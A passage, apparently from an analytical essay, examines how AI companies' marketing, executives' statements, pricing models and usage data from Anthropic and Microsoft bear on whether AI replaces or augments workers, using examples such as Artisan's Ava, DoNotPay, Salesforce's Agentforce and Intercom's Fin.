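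Artisan's customer stories mostly describe companies replacing salespeople or trying to increase sales without much hiring. In one story, still online in late August 2026, Artisan reported that Ava had replaced "5 human BDRs" at Chain of Events, a conference organiser. Artisan's *CookUnity* describes a meal company that wanted to expand its outreach without expanding its headcount. Artisan wrote that the payments company SumUp got more potential sales "without adding a large outbound team". On a page for start-ups, Artisan quoted SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin: "We've replaced our entire outbound sales team with Artisan." Carmichael-Jack names SumUp and CookUnity in the same passage in which he says that customers' teams grow.

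These stories don't necessarily involve dismissals. Chain of Events wanted to avoid the cost of hiring and training a team, so it probably never created the five BDR posts. That still lowers demand for BDRs. One employee now spends four to five hours a week managing the campaigns, while five people on 40-hour weeks would supply 200 hours. With Ava, the company would need at least 40 times as much outreach to give five people full-time work.

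Carmichael-Jack answers that companies should use AI to get five times the output from the team they have, rather than the same output from a fifth of the team. Whether this keeps people employed depends on what counts as output. Ava can send five times as many emails, but salespeople are needed only when somebody replies with interest. On its page for small businesses, Artisan reports that one customer sent 81,785 emails in three months and received 27 positive replies a month, or about one for every thousand emails. SumUp sent over 400,000 in a year and got 8 to 15 positive replies a week, which one salesperson could follow up by phone in a day or two.

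Carmichael-Jack could still be right about the customers he has in mind. A company might employ no BDRs, hire more account executives because of the extra meetings, and end up with a larger sales team. It might also have been growing so fast that it would have hired those account executives without Ava.

To support the claim, Artisan would need to count the BDRs and other sales staff at every customer, including those that cancelled, before the customer bought Ava and again a year later, and compare them with similar companies that never bought it. It could probably get the customers' numbers by asking them. Even a favourable result would not show what happens to sales jobs at the customers' rivals.

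### One product, several audiences

Artisan adapts its pitch to the size of the buyer. It advised start-ups in April 2026 to "Skip the BDR team" and told small businesses in July that "You don't need more reps". Its pitch on a page for large companies is "Quota grows. Headcount doesn't."

A start-up founder who has not yet hired a business development representative (BDR) has no BDRs who might take offence. In a large company, sales managers may have to approve the purchase, which may be why Artisan offers to do the work of new hires without replacing existing staff. It offers all three kinds of buyer more selling for the same spending on people, so all three slogans are replacement claims, even where nobody is dismissed.

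Artisan sometimes makes both kinds of claim at once. Its *AI SDR vs human SDR* (SDR is another name for a BDR) advises most buyers to combine people and software and states that the AI "augments the team; it does not replace it", but it also compares the cost of the software with that of a human rep. *Meet Ava, the only autonomous BDR* gives the price as a fraction of one BDR's salary, with no training and no sick days. The salary comparison is useful only to buyers who might otherwise pay a person to do the work.

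Artisan made its most ambitious claims when it announced funding, including that its AI employees would outperform people at every skill. But funding announcements also advertise the company to customers and recruits, so they aren't a record of what the founders told investors in private.

Unlike Artisan, OpenAI sells to consumers as well as businesses. *The Gap Between AI's Heartwarming Ads And Its Real Goal*, a Search Engine Journal column by the marketer Greg Jarboe, contrasts OpenAI's television-style advertisements, in which people get help with dinner or a fitness routine, with its pitch to businesses. OpenAI has presented its GPT-5.5 model to businesses as a project manager that can plan, write and send a whole sales campaign without further prompting. It also publishes GDPval, a test that compares its models with professionals on tasks from 44 occupations. GPT-5.5 matched or beat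 the professionals 84.9% of the time.

Jarboe calls this score a displacement metric in disguise. He argues that AI companies tell consumers about a helpful companion and investors about automated professional work, but he quotes no investor presentation to support the claim about investors. The test measures the quality of the model's work on selected tasks, which is evidence of exposure to AI rather than displacement. The two messages are compatible, because the same model can suggest a recipe and draft a sales campaign. But someone who sees only the dinner advertisement would have little idea that the company also tests its models on work from 44 occupations.

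### What executives tell investors

Public companies leave a much better record of what they tell investors, because their executives hold a conference call with shareholders and analysts every quarter. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis analysed about 490,000 transcripts of these calls, from 5,198 US companies between 2000 and 2025 (*AI and Productivity*, 2026). The researchers extracted every sentence with a word such as "productive" or "efficiency", along with the sentences before and after it. They then had a small language model, Qwen3-3B, discard irrelevant matches (a "productive meeting", for example) and label the rest by whether the passage also concerned AI, whether the speaker described productivity as rising, falling or unchanged, and whether this had already happened, was happening or lay in the future.

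The remaining 910,955 sentences about productivity averaged fewer than two per call. The share mentioning AI was close to zero before ChatGPT, rose quickly in 2023, levelled off in 2024 and reached about 15% by the end of 2025. With an average number of productivity sentences per call, a 15% share would mean one sentence about AI and productivity for every three or four calls, though executives discussed productivity more than average in 2025.

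About 95% of executives' sentences about AI and productivity concerned future gains, compared with roughly three quarters of their other sentences about productivity. The share was similar in 2023 and 2025, so executives had not noticeably shifted from forecasts to results after two years of experience with the technology. They described productivity as rising in 95% of the AI sentences and 75% of the others. The economy-wide productivity measure that the researchers cite for comparison grew by only 0.07% over the four quarters to early 2026. That measure covers all businesses, including the many that barely use AI, so it can't show whether a particular executive was wrong.

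The researchers give no error rate for the model's labels, and a small model could easily mislabel a cautious report of a current gain as a forecast. Such errors would have to be very common to change the overall result. For employment, the bigger limitation is that an executive who forecasts higher productivity may plan to sell more or to employ fewer people, and either plan can please investors. The study also ends in 2025, before many executives changed how they spoke about jobs.

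### DoNotPay's "robot lawyer"

Regulators can challenge a claim that AI can replace workers. In September 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, announced a complaint against DoNotPay, which sold subscriptions to an AI chatbot it advertised as "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC (2025) alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether the service worked at the level of a human lawyer when it drew up documents and gave advice, and that the company had not hired lawyers to check the service's legal features.

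The FTC's commissioners approved a final order against DoNotPay by five votes to none on 16 January 2025, and the agency announced it on 11 February, according to MLex's *US FTC finalizes order over bogus 'robot lawyer' AI claims* (2025). The company had to pay $193,000 and write to people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023. It may not advertise that an online product performs a professional service like a human unless it has evidence for the claim.

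DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the FTC's allegations, according to ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*, so no court decided how the chatbot compared with a lawyer. In letters to people who had commented on the case, the FTC listed two advertising claims that it considered false or misleading. One was that the service could check a small business's website for legal violations using only the customer's email address. The FTC listed the comparison with a human lawyer separately, as a claim that the company could not substantiate, so it did not need to prove that the chatbot was worse.

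To meet that standard, DoNotPay would probably have had to hire lawyers to test its claim that the service could replace them. The agency examined whether customers got what the company advertised and did not consider the effect on lawyers' jobs. Many subscribers would probably never have paid a lawyer, so even if the service had been as good as DoNotPay claimed, it might have taken little work from the profession.

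### Softer language in 2026

In 2026 several prominent executives began to play down the link between AI and job losses. Gizmodo's *The CEOs are No Longer (Publicly) Threatening to Replace Humans With AI* collected examples in June. Mustafa Suleyman, now head of Microsoft's AI division, said at Davos in 2024 that AI models "are fundamentally labor-replacing tools". Early in 2026 he told the *Financial Times* that most tasks of lawyers, accountants and others who work at a computer "will be fully automated" within 12 to 18 months. By June he was pointing out that he had said "tasks" and had not meant jobs.

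Suleyman did say "tasks", and the distinction between tasks and jobs is sound, but his forecast could still mean job losses. If software saves half of the hours in a job, output has to double to keep everyone employed, and he gave no reason to expect companies to want twice as much accounting.

Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has described the industry's goal as computing in which "nobody has to program". In 2026 he warned that frightening people away from software engineering would leave the world short of engineers. He compared this with predictions ten years earlier that AI would make radiologists unnecessary, although hospitals are now short of them. He said that reading scans is a task, while the job is caring for patients. Huang's example is better evidence than Suleyman's because it includes an outcome, but one occupation can't show what will happen to others.

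Employers have drawn similar distinctions about their own layoffs. Axios' *CEOs shift messaging around AI and layoffs* contrasts these distinctions with earlier boasts, such as payments company Klarna's statement that its AI assistant did the work of 700 agents.

| Company | Cuts in 2026 | What its executives said about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Etsy | 220 jobs | AI did not drive the cuts, but it is changing the skills the company needs |
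| Patreon | 20% of staff | The cuts did not rest on a belief that AI can replace people, but AI has transformed how the company operates |
| Microsoft | 4,800 roles | AI is not replacing these roles, but it is changing how work gets done |

All three companies deny that AI replaces workers, then describe it as important to their work. Both statements can be true. But an employer that cut jobs because AI can do some of its staff's work could say the same thing, if it takes "replacement" to mean software taking over a whole job.

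Many companies have not changed their tone. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, cut about 700 jobs in May as its chief executive described plans to rebuild around smaller "AI-native" teams. In July, employers cited AI for more announced job cuts than any other reason.

Polls help explain why executives are being careful. In a CBS News and YouGov poll of 2,287 American adults in August 2026, 61% expected AI to mean fewer economic opportunities for most people and 21% expected more. In a Pew survey of 3,488 adults in June, 73% of those under 30 expected fewer jobs over the next two decades. A Reuters and Ipsos poll cited by Gizmodo found that more than half of Americans worried that AI would put someone in their household out of work, and NBC found that 26% viewed AI positively.

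These polls measure expectations, which people may have picked up partly from the executives' earlier statements. They also don't show that fear rose in 2026, because the pollsters asked different questions. According to a figure cited by IBTimes UK, 71% of Americans worried in 2025 that AI would put people permanently out of work, so executives who now speak gently had good reason to know about the fear a year earlier.

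By 2026, fear of AI could do AI companies more harm than before. Gizmodo notes that local opposition had begun to block data centres, graduating students were booing speakers who mentioned AI, and OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public.

### Better knowledge or reputation management

Executives may also have softened their language because they learned more about what AI can do. In 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that jobs would definitely go away. In 2026, he told Reuters that he had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level office jobs by then and was "delighted to be wrong".

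Artisan has also had problems to learn from. Carmichael-Jack (2026), in *Do AI SDRs actually work?*, admits that AI sales agents were oversold in 2023 and 2024, and that many sellers automated the easiest fifth of the job and called the result an autonomous rep. AIM Research describes early versions of Ava as prone to making up sales pitches, and CookUnity's first two months with it went badly. After two years of such problems, someone might well stop telling companies to do without people.

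Carmichael-Jack said within weeks of launching the slogan that he didn't believe it, so Artisan can't have dropped it because he changed his mind about hiring. Product limitations don't seem to explain the decision either, because Artisan dropped the slogan just as its software, Ava, was taking over more of the work. By his count, over 90% of customers now let Ava run autonomously.

An Etsy spokesperson told Axios that the company chose its wording deliberately, to "acknowledge those two truths" about its layoffs and to avoid looking like just another company replacing people. Advisers gave Axios similar guidance for other companies, such as not turning layoffs into a celebration of AI. Etsy's statement may still be true, but it is weak evidence about what AI did there, because the company had a reason to make it whether or not it was true.

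The harsher language also had a commercial purpose. Olson (2026), in *AI's White Collar Wipeout Is All Part of the Hype*, argues that fear has been the AI industry's best sales pitch, and the failure of Artisan's "Upskill with AI" slogan fits her argument. If executives exaggerated job losses to attract buyers and investors, their quieter tone may be closer to what they believed all along.

Comparing what companies tell different audiences can help separate the explanations for the new language. An executive who has learned that AI can't replace a sales team should stop telling buyers that it can, whereas a company worried about its reputation could change its billboards and public essays but leave its sales pages alone. San Francisco's billboards have changed. *Three billboards outside San Francisco, California* (Il Foglio, September 2026) found the word "human" attached to AI products all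 over the city and compared it to "plant-based" on airport food.

Artisan still advertised in late August, the month it retired the slogan, that one AI BDR had replaced five human ones. In a job posting from the same weeks, *Strategy & Operations*, it said it offered customers "a full AI sales team". Artisan seems more likely to have dropped the slogan to protect its reputation than because it had learned something new, although a small company may just have been slow to update its website.

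Altman's remark is harder to classify. OpenAI benefits from public calm about AI as much as anyone, and one of its executives, Chris Lehane, has said that AI companies need to do a much better job of explaining why the technology will be good for people. But Altman's remark was about whether jobs have disappeared, which can be checked against employment records whatever his motive was.

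## What pricing shows about whether a product replaces labour

A company can easily drop a slogan, but changing what it charges for alters its revenue, so price lists may be better evidence than advertisements of how sellers expect customers to use AI. Most sellers charge either for each employee who uses the software or for the work the software does.

### Charging for each user

Business software companies have long sold "seats", licences that let one employee use a program for a month. Salesforce did so for 25 years, on the principle of "one license, one seat, one human", as Miami Herald's *Salesforce makes gutsy bet to win AI agent race* (2026) puts it. Microsoft also charges per seat for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Word, Excel and Outlook. Large companies pay $30 per user a month on top of their office software, according to AlphaBOLD's *Guide to Microsoft Copilot Pricing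 & Licensing*. Smaller businesses pay $21.

A seller that charges per seat loses revenue when a customer cuts staff. SaaStr points out that if Copilot makes a team 30% more productive, the customer eventually needs fewer seats (77 instead of 100, if it wants no extra output). Microsoft could make up the lost revenue by charging more per seat, and SaaStr interprets Microsoft's July 2026 price rises as a bet on doing so. Microsoft (2025) presented the rises as accompanying new AI, security and management features.

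Per-user pricing gives Microsoft only a weak reason to want customers to keep their staff. Suppose Copilot lets 80 support staff do the work of 100, and each costs $2,500 a month. The employer can save $50,000 a month by cutting 20 jobs, while Microsoft loses $600 in fees. Microsoft could recover that by raising the monthly price for the remaining 80 users from $30 to $37.50. A per-user price is consistent with a claim that a product assists workers, but it does little to discourage an employer from shrinking the team or hiring fewer people.

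### Charging for the work

Fin is an AI agent that answers customer support enquiries. Its maker, formerly called Intercom, is now also called Fin, and Salesforce (2026) agreed in June to buy the company for about $3.6 billion. The agent launched in 2023 at 99 cents per resolved case, according to Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin*. Salesforce sells its own AI agents as Agentforce and charges for them in several ways. The table combines the Microsoft prices above with those that Fin's *Get the #1 AI Agent* and Salesforce's *Agentforce Pricing* listed in the second half of 2026.

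| Product | What the buyer pays for | List price | When the seller earns more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Each user, per month | $30 ($21 for smaller businesses) | More employees have licences |
| Fin's Copilot for support staff | Each user, per month | $35 | More employees have licences |
| Agentforce add-ons for employees | Each user, per month | $125 or $150 | More employees have licences |
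| Agentforce credits | Each action, such as updating a record | $0.10 | Agents carry out more steps |
| Agentforce conversations | Each conversation with a customer | $2 | More customers talk to the agent |
| Agentforce Help Agent | Each case resolved without staff | $2 | The agent settles more cases alone |
| Fin | Each "outcome", usually a case resolved without staff | $0.99 | The agent settles more cases alone |

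A buyer who pays per resolved case will naturally compare the price with the cost of having an employee handle the same case. Salesforce intends this comparison, according to Constellation Research's *Salesforce takes a run at outcome-based Help Agent pricing*. Salesforce has also explained its prices by comparing them to hourly pay, with the examples of $300 for a lawyer and $30 for a neighbour's teenager who mows the lawn. A flat fee per AI agent invites comparison with a whole salary, as in Artisan's advertising for Ava.

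Charging per resolution is the pricing method closest to a replacement claim, because the seller earns more with every case that bypasses the staff. But the seller also defines "resolved". Fin counts a case as resolved if the customer asks for no further help after its last answer. It also charges 99 cents when it completes an agreed procedure and then passes the case to a person, so some of the work it bills for assists the support team.

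Salesforce charges nothing if the customer asks for a person or leaves negative feedback. But Martin's *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options* reports that if a customer stops replying after a short exchange, Salesforce counts the conversation as a $2 resolution two hours later, or ten minutes later for phone calls. If that customer gave up and emails the next day, the company using Agentforce pays for both the resolution and an employee's time.

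Pricing per action is the least useful guide to whether a product replaces labour. In one of Salesforce's examples, an agent looks up a customer's order without an employee's help, which takes two actions and costs 20 cents. In another, an agent helps an employee manage a case, which takes three actions and costs 30 cents. The customer pays for both with the same credits, although the first agent does a support worker's task and the second helps a worker do a task faster.

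### How the units have changed since 2024

When Salesforce launched Agentforce in late 2024, it charged $2 per conversation. In May 2025, it introduced credits, which cut the price of an order query from $2 to 20 cents (Salesforce, 2025). It also let customers convert user licences into credits for "digital labor", or credits into licences. A customer that cuts its support team can therefore spend the licence money on AI agents instead, and Salesforce keeps the revenue.

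By December 2025, Salesforce was moving back towards charging per user. TechRadar's *Salesforce says per-user pricing will be new AI norm* reports that Marc Benioff said customers had pushed for more flexibility, and that Miguel Milano, the chief revenue officer, predicted that most companies would also employ more people. Forrester's *AI Agents Become Economic Actors* describes how Salesforce also began to offer unlimited use of its agents for a fixed fee over two or three years. A customer with such a contract pays nothing extra for each additional case, so it has a strong reason to give the agents as much work as they can do.

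The price per resolution followed in July 2026. In August, Benioff told investors that large customers could also agree contracts that base payment on the extra sales AI brings in or the customer-service costs it saves. 董 writes in *Salesforce为例，AI改变软件“定价模式”*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, that OpenAI has offered some large customers the option of paying only when its AI completes a task. Basing payment on customer-service savings ties Salesforce's income to the customer's labour costs more directly than any earlier pricing unit did.

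Microsoft has kept its price per user but charges separately for agents that act on their own. Triggering one uses 25 credits, according to SAMexpert. At AlphaBOLD's price of $200 for 25,000 credits, that comes to 20 cents.

Most buyers have not moved to paying for results. Futurum's *Salesforce's Agentforce Help Agent Bets on Pay-Per-Resolution* reports that 18.7% of 830 enterprise decision makers surveyed in the first half of 2026 used outcome-based pricing. Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Pricing Split*, reports a later Futurum survey in which buyers who paid separately for generative AI liked per-seat pricing best (42.3%) and outcome pricing much less (21.1%). For ordinary software, per-seat pricing came last, at 12.6%. Kirkpatrick argues that buyers cannot yet forecast their use of AI and want a predictable bill. If so, a company may buy AI by the seat because of how it budgets, whether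 or not it plans to keep its staff.

### Hours saved times wage

Whatever the pricing unit, a common way for buyers to estimate their return is to multiply the hours a tool saves by the wage. If Copilot saves each of 100 employees two hours a week, and they earn $30 an hour, the time saved over 48 working weeks is worth $288,000. The licences cost $36,000, so the company seems to get back $8 for every dollar it spends.

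But the company's payroll is the same as before, and its costs have risen by $36,000. The company benefits financially only if it pays for fewer hours, for instance by cutting overtime or leaving posts empty, or if it uses the freed hours for work that brings in revenue. The 200 hours saved each week add up to five full-time jobs, but they are spread across 100 people, often a few minutes at a time, so managers would have to redistribute everyone's work to remove five jobs.

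The licences pay for themselves if each employee puts 15 of the 120 minutes to paid use, so a company can sensibly buy the tool without planning to cut jobs. Getting the full $288,000 is much harder. If the finance director has already put that figure in next year's budget and there is no extra work to sell, the money has to come out of the payroll, and some of the staff the tool was bought to help could lose their jobs.

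The *SoI Playbook* (2026), from the investment firm Activant Capital, gives an example in which time savings came with more staff. The AI search company Perplexity automated over half of its support tickets and saved about ten hours per employee a week, while its headcount tripled. Ten hours is a quarter of a working week, which is hard to believe if the figure covers every employee. Perplexity's payroll probably rose, so any saving would have been in support staff it did not have to hire.

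### A contact centre's bill

The same problem arises when a company pays per case. Suppose a contact centre handles 10,000 contacts a month with 20 employees, who each cost $2,500 a month. That comes to $50,000 a month, or $5 per contact. The company then buys an AI agent that resolves half of the contacts at $1 each.

| Situation | Paid for AI | Paid to staff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff handle everything | $0 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
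| AI resolves half, the rest take as long as before | $5,000 | $25,000 | $30,000 |
| AI resolves half, the rest take 25% longer | $5,000 | $31,250 | $36,250 |
| As above, but AI costs $2 for every conversation | $20,000 | $31,250 | $51,250 |
| AI resolves half, the company keeps all its staff | $5,000 | $50,000 | $55,000 |

A seller would probably show the buyer the second row. The third is more realistic, because the AI is likely to settle the easy contacts and leave people with the long ones. The extra time reduces the $20,000 saving by $6,250. The remaining contacts would have to take 80% longer to eliminate the saving.

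The fourth row assumes that every contact starts with the AI and that the company pays for each conversation, including the half passed to a person. At $2 per conversation, the company would spend more than it did without AI. At $2 per resolution, the same agent would bring the total to $41,250, so the pricing unit alone can determine whether the purchase saves money.

In the last row, the AI works as the seller promised and the bill still rises by 10%. The $5 per contact is an average, and the company pays its staff by the month, so nobody's pay falls by $5 when the AI handles a contact. The saving in the third row appears only once the team shrinks from 20 people to 12 or 13. The company might prefer to keep everyone and offer shorter queues, but then its service would improve without lowering its bill.

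An AI could plausibly resolve half of all contacts. Salesforce reports that Agentforce resolved 70% of 4.3 million enquiries on its own help site, although some of those customers may simply have stopped replying.

### The wage bill as a market

Investors have reason to prefer companies that charge for finished work. Businesses spend far more on pay than on software, so these companies can compete for a much larger budget. Activant Capital calls this a shift from "software as a service" to "service as a software".

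Intercom charges per employee for its helpdesk and Copilot, which assist workers, and per resolved case for Fin, an AI agent that can replace them. If a contact centre pays $29 for a helpdesk seat and $35 for Copilot for each of its 20 employees, Intercom earns $1,280 a month. If Fin also resolves 5,000 cases a month at $0.99 each, Intercom earns another $4,950. If the team then shrinks to 13, Intercom loses $448 from the empty seats but still earns more than four times the original $1,280. Sacra's *From Seats to Per-Resolution Pricing* quotes Intercom's founders as saying in an interview that "we may need to cannibalize a little bit of our seat business".

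Olson argues that fear sells AI, and *The billion-dollar justification* (Stout, 2026) applies this to investors. It argues that models cost so much to train and run that a promise of 20% faster work cannot justify the investment, but a promise to transform the whole labour market might. Stout runs webAI, an AI company, and advocates putting AI under the control of its users, so he has a commercial interest in the argument.

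The wage bill is also a poor estimate of what AI companies could earn. In the contact centre, pay falls by $18,750 while the seller collects about $5,000. The buyer keeps the rest, and competition between sellers could lower the price further. AI could therefore displace much paid work while bringing in modest revenue.

A low price doesn't even show that the software does the work cheaply. *Outcome Unit Gross Margin Is the Test of Outcome-Based AI Pricing* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that when Intercom began charging 99 cents per resolution, it expected each one to cost $1.21. It was betting that its costs would fall, and its chief executive has since said that the business became as profitable as ordinary software.

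### What seat counts can show

If AI were reducing office employment quickly, companies that charge per user should be losing seats. In *Software is dead* (2026), Activant Capital expects paid seats to stay flat or fall as customers need fewer people. Randall tested this in *Has the "SaaSpocalypse" Come for CX Technology Providers?*, using the latest annual results of 24 companies that sell customer-service, sales and marketing technology. He found strong evidence that they were moving away from charging only by the seat, but no general fall in seats. Commercial seats for Microsoft's office software grew by 6%.

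These results count against a sudden collapse in office jobs, but smaller changes would be hard to see in them. For example, a company that dismisses 50 support staff and hires 60 engineers would need more Microsoft seats. SaaStr reports that some Salesforce customers have already cut seats by 10% because AI has made their support staff more efficient.

Seats can also disappear while the employees stay. Bain, a consulting firm, imagines a customer that buys 450 seats instead of 500 and lets an agent do the rest of the work. The 50 people without seats might have lost their jobs, or they might have stopped logging in because an agent now updates the records for them.

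Figures on how much work agents do are just as hard to translate into jobs. In December 2026, Salesforce stopped publishing Agentforce's revenue and instead reported that its agents had completed 7.2 billion tasks in the quarter, according to *Salesforce Stops Reporting AI Revenue After Four Quarters* (Faisal, 2026). Nobody can convert that number into hours of work without knowing how long each task would have taken a person and whether anyone would have done it at all.

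## How much of the work AI systems take over in use

A seller's count of completed tasks leaves out the work people still did alongside the software. The companies that run AI models have better evidence because they have the users' conversations. Anthropic and Microsoft have published analyses of how their users divide work with AI, and outside researchers have tested how much work AI can finish without help.

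### How Anthropic sorts conversations

For its Economic Index, Anthropic samples conversations with Claude and has Claude read them, so its researchers see totals rather than people's messages. Claude matches each conversation to a task in the O*NET list and to one of five patterns of use. Anthropic counts directive use and feedback loops as automation, and task iteration, learning and validation as augmentation.

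In the first sample, Handa and colleagues found that most directive conversations asked for a piece of writing, such as a business email, and most feedback loops concerned computer code. In these loops, the user ran Claude's code, pasted the error message back into the chat and tried the next version. It seems fair to call this automation because the user, though busy, mostly carries messages between two machines, much like the leftover operators Licklider described as being there to help.

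Other cases are harder to classify. Handa and colleagues illustrate task iteration, a form of augmentation, with a user who asks for a marketing strategy and then wants "some concrete metrics" added. In its June 2026 report, Anthropic illustrates the feedback loop, a form of automation, with a user who has an email edited and then wants it more casual. It is hard to see why the two examples belong in different categories.

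The classification of feedback loops explains only part of the 78.7% augmentation share in *The AI Skills Shift*, which counts them as augmentation. Moving them back to automation would raise the paper's automation share to 53.8%, more than Anthropic found in any chat sample up to February 2026. Feedback loops make up 32.5% of the paper's total, but only 10% to 16% of the conversations in the Anthropic samples below. The paper uses a list of 3,364 tasks and probably gives rarely requested tasks the same weight as common ones. It also reports Anthropic's ratio of augmentation to automation as roughly 4 to 1, but Handa and colleagues' figures of 57% and 43% give a ratio of 1.3 to 1.

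### Changes since the first report

Companies can build Claude into their own software through a programming interface (API), so that a program, rather than a person in a chat window, sends the requests. Anthropic began publishing figures for this business traffic in September 2025.

| Date of the conversations | Augmentation in chat | Automation in chat | Directive use in chat | Automation in business traffic |
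|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 and January 2025 | 57% | 43% | 27% | no figure |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% | 39% | 77% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% | 32% | about 75% |

Directive use is part of automation. The later rows fall short of 100% because a few conversations fit none of the five patterns.

*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) gives two possible explanations for the jump in directive use between the first two rows. Claude might have become good enough to do more tasks in one go, which would put the people who do those tasks at greater risk. Or users might have learned to delegate, in which case workers who adapt well could earn more.

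Three months later, much of the jump had disappeared. The January 2026 *Anthropic Economic Index report* suggests that new features, such as creating files and remembering earlier conversations, had drawn people back into working alongside Claude. Later data also count somewhat against the idea that people learn to delegate. In the March 2026 *Anthropic Economic Index report*, people who had signed up at least six months earlier gave Claude fewer directive requests and iterated more than newer users did. The two groups may simply be different kinds of people, since early users who disliked Claude have left.

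Some of the change between reports comes from Anthropic switching the version of Claude that sorts the conversations. Appel and colleagues sorted the August conversations with both versions, and the automation share was 45% with the older one and 49% with the newer one. That difference is as large as the whole fall in automation between August and November, when Anthropic changed versions again. The rise in directive use since the first report is better supported, because it also appeared with the older version, though it was smaller.

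In February 2026 the augmentation share in chat reached 53%, according to PPC Land, a trade publication. By then, much delegated work was moving out of chat as programmers switched to Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs code by itself and whose requests reach Anthropic as business traffic. Between August 2025 and February 2026, the share of computing and mathematical tasks fell by 18% in chat and rose by 14% in business traffic.

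When users move automating work from chat to Claude Code, the augmentation share in chat can rise even if everyone delegates as much as before. Suppose 45 of 100 chat conversations are automating, and the users in ten of those switch to Claude Code. That leaves 35 automating conversations out of 90 in chat, so the automating share falls from 45% to 39%.

The move should have raised the automation share of business traffic, but that share fell sharply in February. Claude Code breaks one job into many small requests, and Anthropic labels each one separately, without linking it to earlier ones. A programmer who hands over an afternoon's work could therefore generate dozens of records that don't look like a handover. Even together, the two automation shares are a poor guide to whether automation grew that winter.

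In November 2025, only 46% of the chat conversations were for work, while 35% were personal and 19% were coursework. A student who has Claude write an essay therefore raises the automation share as much as an accountant who has it write a report. The chat samples also leave out companies on Anthropic's business plans, where much office use presumably happens.

### Autonomy in chat and in agents

Claude may make few decisions even when the automation share is high. Anthropic's example is a user who asks for a paragraph to be translated into French, handing over the whole task but leaving Claude little to decide. Anthropic has therefore also published a rating of autonomy since January 2026, from 1 ("none") to 5 ("extreme").

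In the June 2026 report, calculations and translations were near the bottom of the autonomy scale, and apps, games and presentations were near the top. Anthropic also compared the same kinds of output in Claude Code and in chat, which for this comparison included Cowork, its agent for office tasks. Autonomy was higher in Claude Code for 26 of 31 kinds of output, and by 0.37 points on average. That difference is modest, given that chat conversations had averaged around 3.5 the previous November.

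About a third of the gap between chat and Claude Code arises because people ask Claude Code for different things, and the rest because they delegate more of the work on the same kinds of task. The median chat conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one contained a single human prompt. Claude Code users more often choose Anthropic's most capable models, but that explains only part of the gap, which was still 0.26 points when Sonnet models did the work in both.

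The blog post example is the clearest sign in the Index that a product's design affects how much work people hand over. It is weaker evidence of how long the writer spends on the post. A single prompt may contain a page of instructions that took an hour to write, and the writer may spend another hour editing the result where Anthropic can't see it. People who write blog posts in a programming tool are also unusual, and some have probably set up a routine for it.

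Anthropic sees a more reassuring pattern in well-paid work. In conversations that match the best-paid third of occupations, Claude writes 1.34 times as much per reply as in the worst-paid third, but users also take 1.53 times as many turns. Anthropic concludes that if people stay involved in the most valuable tasks, the pattern looks more like augmenting labour than displacing it. But these conversations include only people who still have a part in the work. The seniors who settle refunds with an AI tool would look just as involved, even though the juniors who used to prepare the cases would be missing from the data.

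As of mid-November 2026, Anthropic still listed June as the latest update to the Index, but it had since published figures on its own staff. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by employees. An hour of an agent's work isn't equivalent to an hour of a person's, and one employee can run several agents at once, so the ratio doesn't mean that AI did six sevenths of the work. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Staff in that position can't check each result the way a support worker checks a drafted reply, and they have begun building tools to monitor the agents instead.

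### What the user wants and what the AI does

In *Working with AI* (2025), Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues at Microsoft studied 200,000 American conversations with Bing Copilot, a free chatbot, from January to September 2024. For each conversation, a language model listed the work activities the user was trying to accomplish and, separately, those the AI performed, drawing both lists from the same 332 activities in O*NET. If a support worker asks why a customer's router keeps losing its connection, the worker's goal is to solve a technical problem, and the AI's action is to explain one.

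In 40% of conversations, none of the activities that the user pursued matched those that the AI performed. For every activity that a user pursued, the AI performed two on average, mostly explaining, teaching, advising and other kinds of service.

When a support worker asks Claude about the refund rules, Anthropic's categories count the exchange only as learning, while Microsoft's scheme also counts it as an AI doing the work of a trainer.

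Tomlinson and colleagues then score each occupation. For occupation i, the score is

a_i = Σ_j [f_j ≥ 0.05%] × c_j × s_j × w_ij,

where j runs over the occupation's activities. The bracket equals 1 if activity j makes up at least 0.05% of Copilot use and 0 otherwise. The other terms are c, the share of conversations in which the AI completed the task, s, the share in which it could handle at least a moderate part of the activity, and w, the activity's weight in the occupation.

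Suppose answering enquiries makes up half of a support job, with c at 0.9 and s at 0.5. Keeping records makes up 30%, with c at 0.8 and s at 0.4. Calming angry customers makes up the remaining 20% but hardly ever appears in Copilot, so it adds nothing to the score. The total is 0.225 + 0.096 + 0, or about 0.32. The researchers calculate one score from users' goals and another from the AI's actions, then average them. Among groups of occupations, the average runs from 0.38 for media and communication workers to 0.03 for forest and conservation workers. The score is useful mainly for comparing occupations. A score of 0.32 doesn't mean that AI does 32% of the job, because the level depends on the researchers' choice of a 0.05% threshold.

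The separate scores suggest that workers in media and financial operations are relatively likely to hand tasks over to AI, while in food preparation and repair work AI is more likely to assist. Across activities, Copilot could help users with a larger part of the work than it could do itself.

The labels are rough. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement between two people sorting the same conversations was about 0.51, and agreement between people and the language model was about 0.40. Much of the difficulty is that O*NET's activities overlap.

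Counts, Chen and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise in *AI in the Enterprise* with Microsoft 365 Copilot, which people use mostly for work. In 105,000 chat conversations from February 2026, users pursued 1.68 activities per conversation and Copilot performed 3.26. The ratio was again about two to one, although the models had improved a great deal since 2024. The sample covers only chat, not what Copilot does directly inside a document or an email thread.

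Counts and colleagues describe this use as generally assistive toward users' goals. That is true, but software that did the entire job would also serve its user's goal, such as an employer's goal of clearing the support queue.

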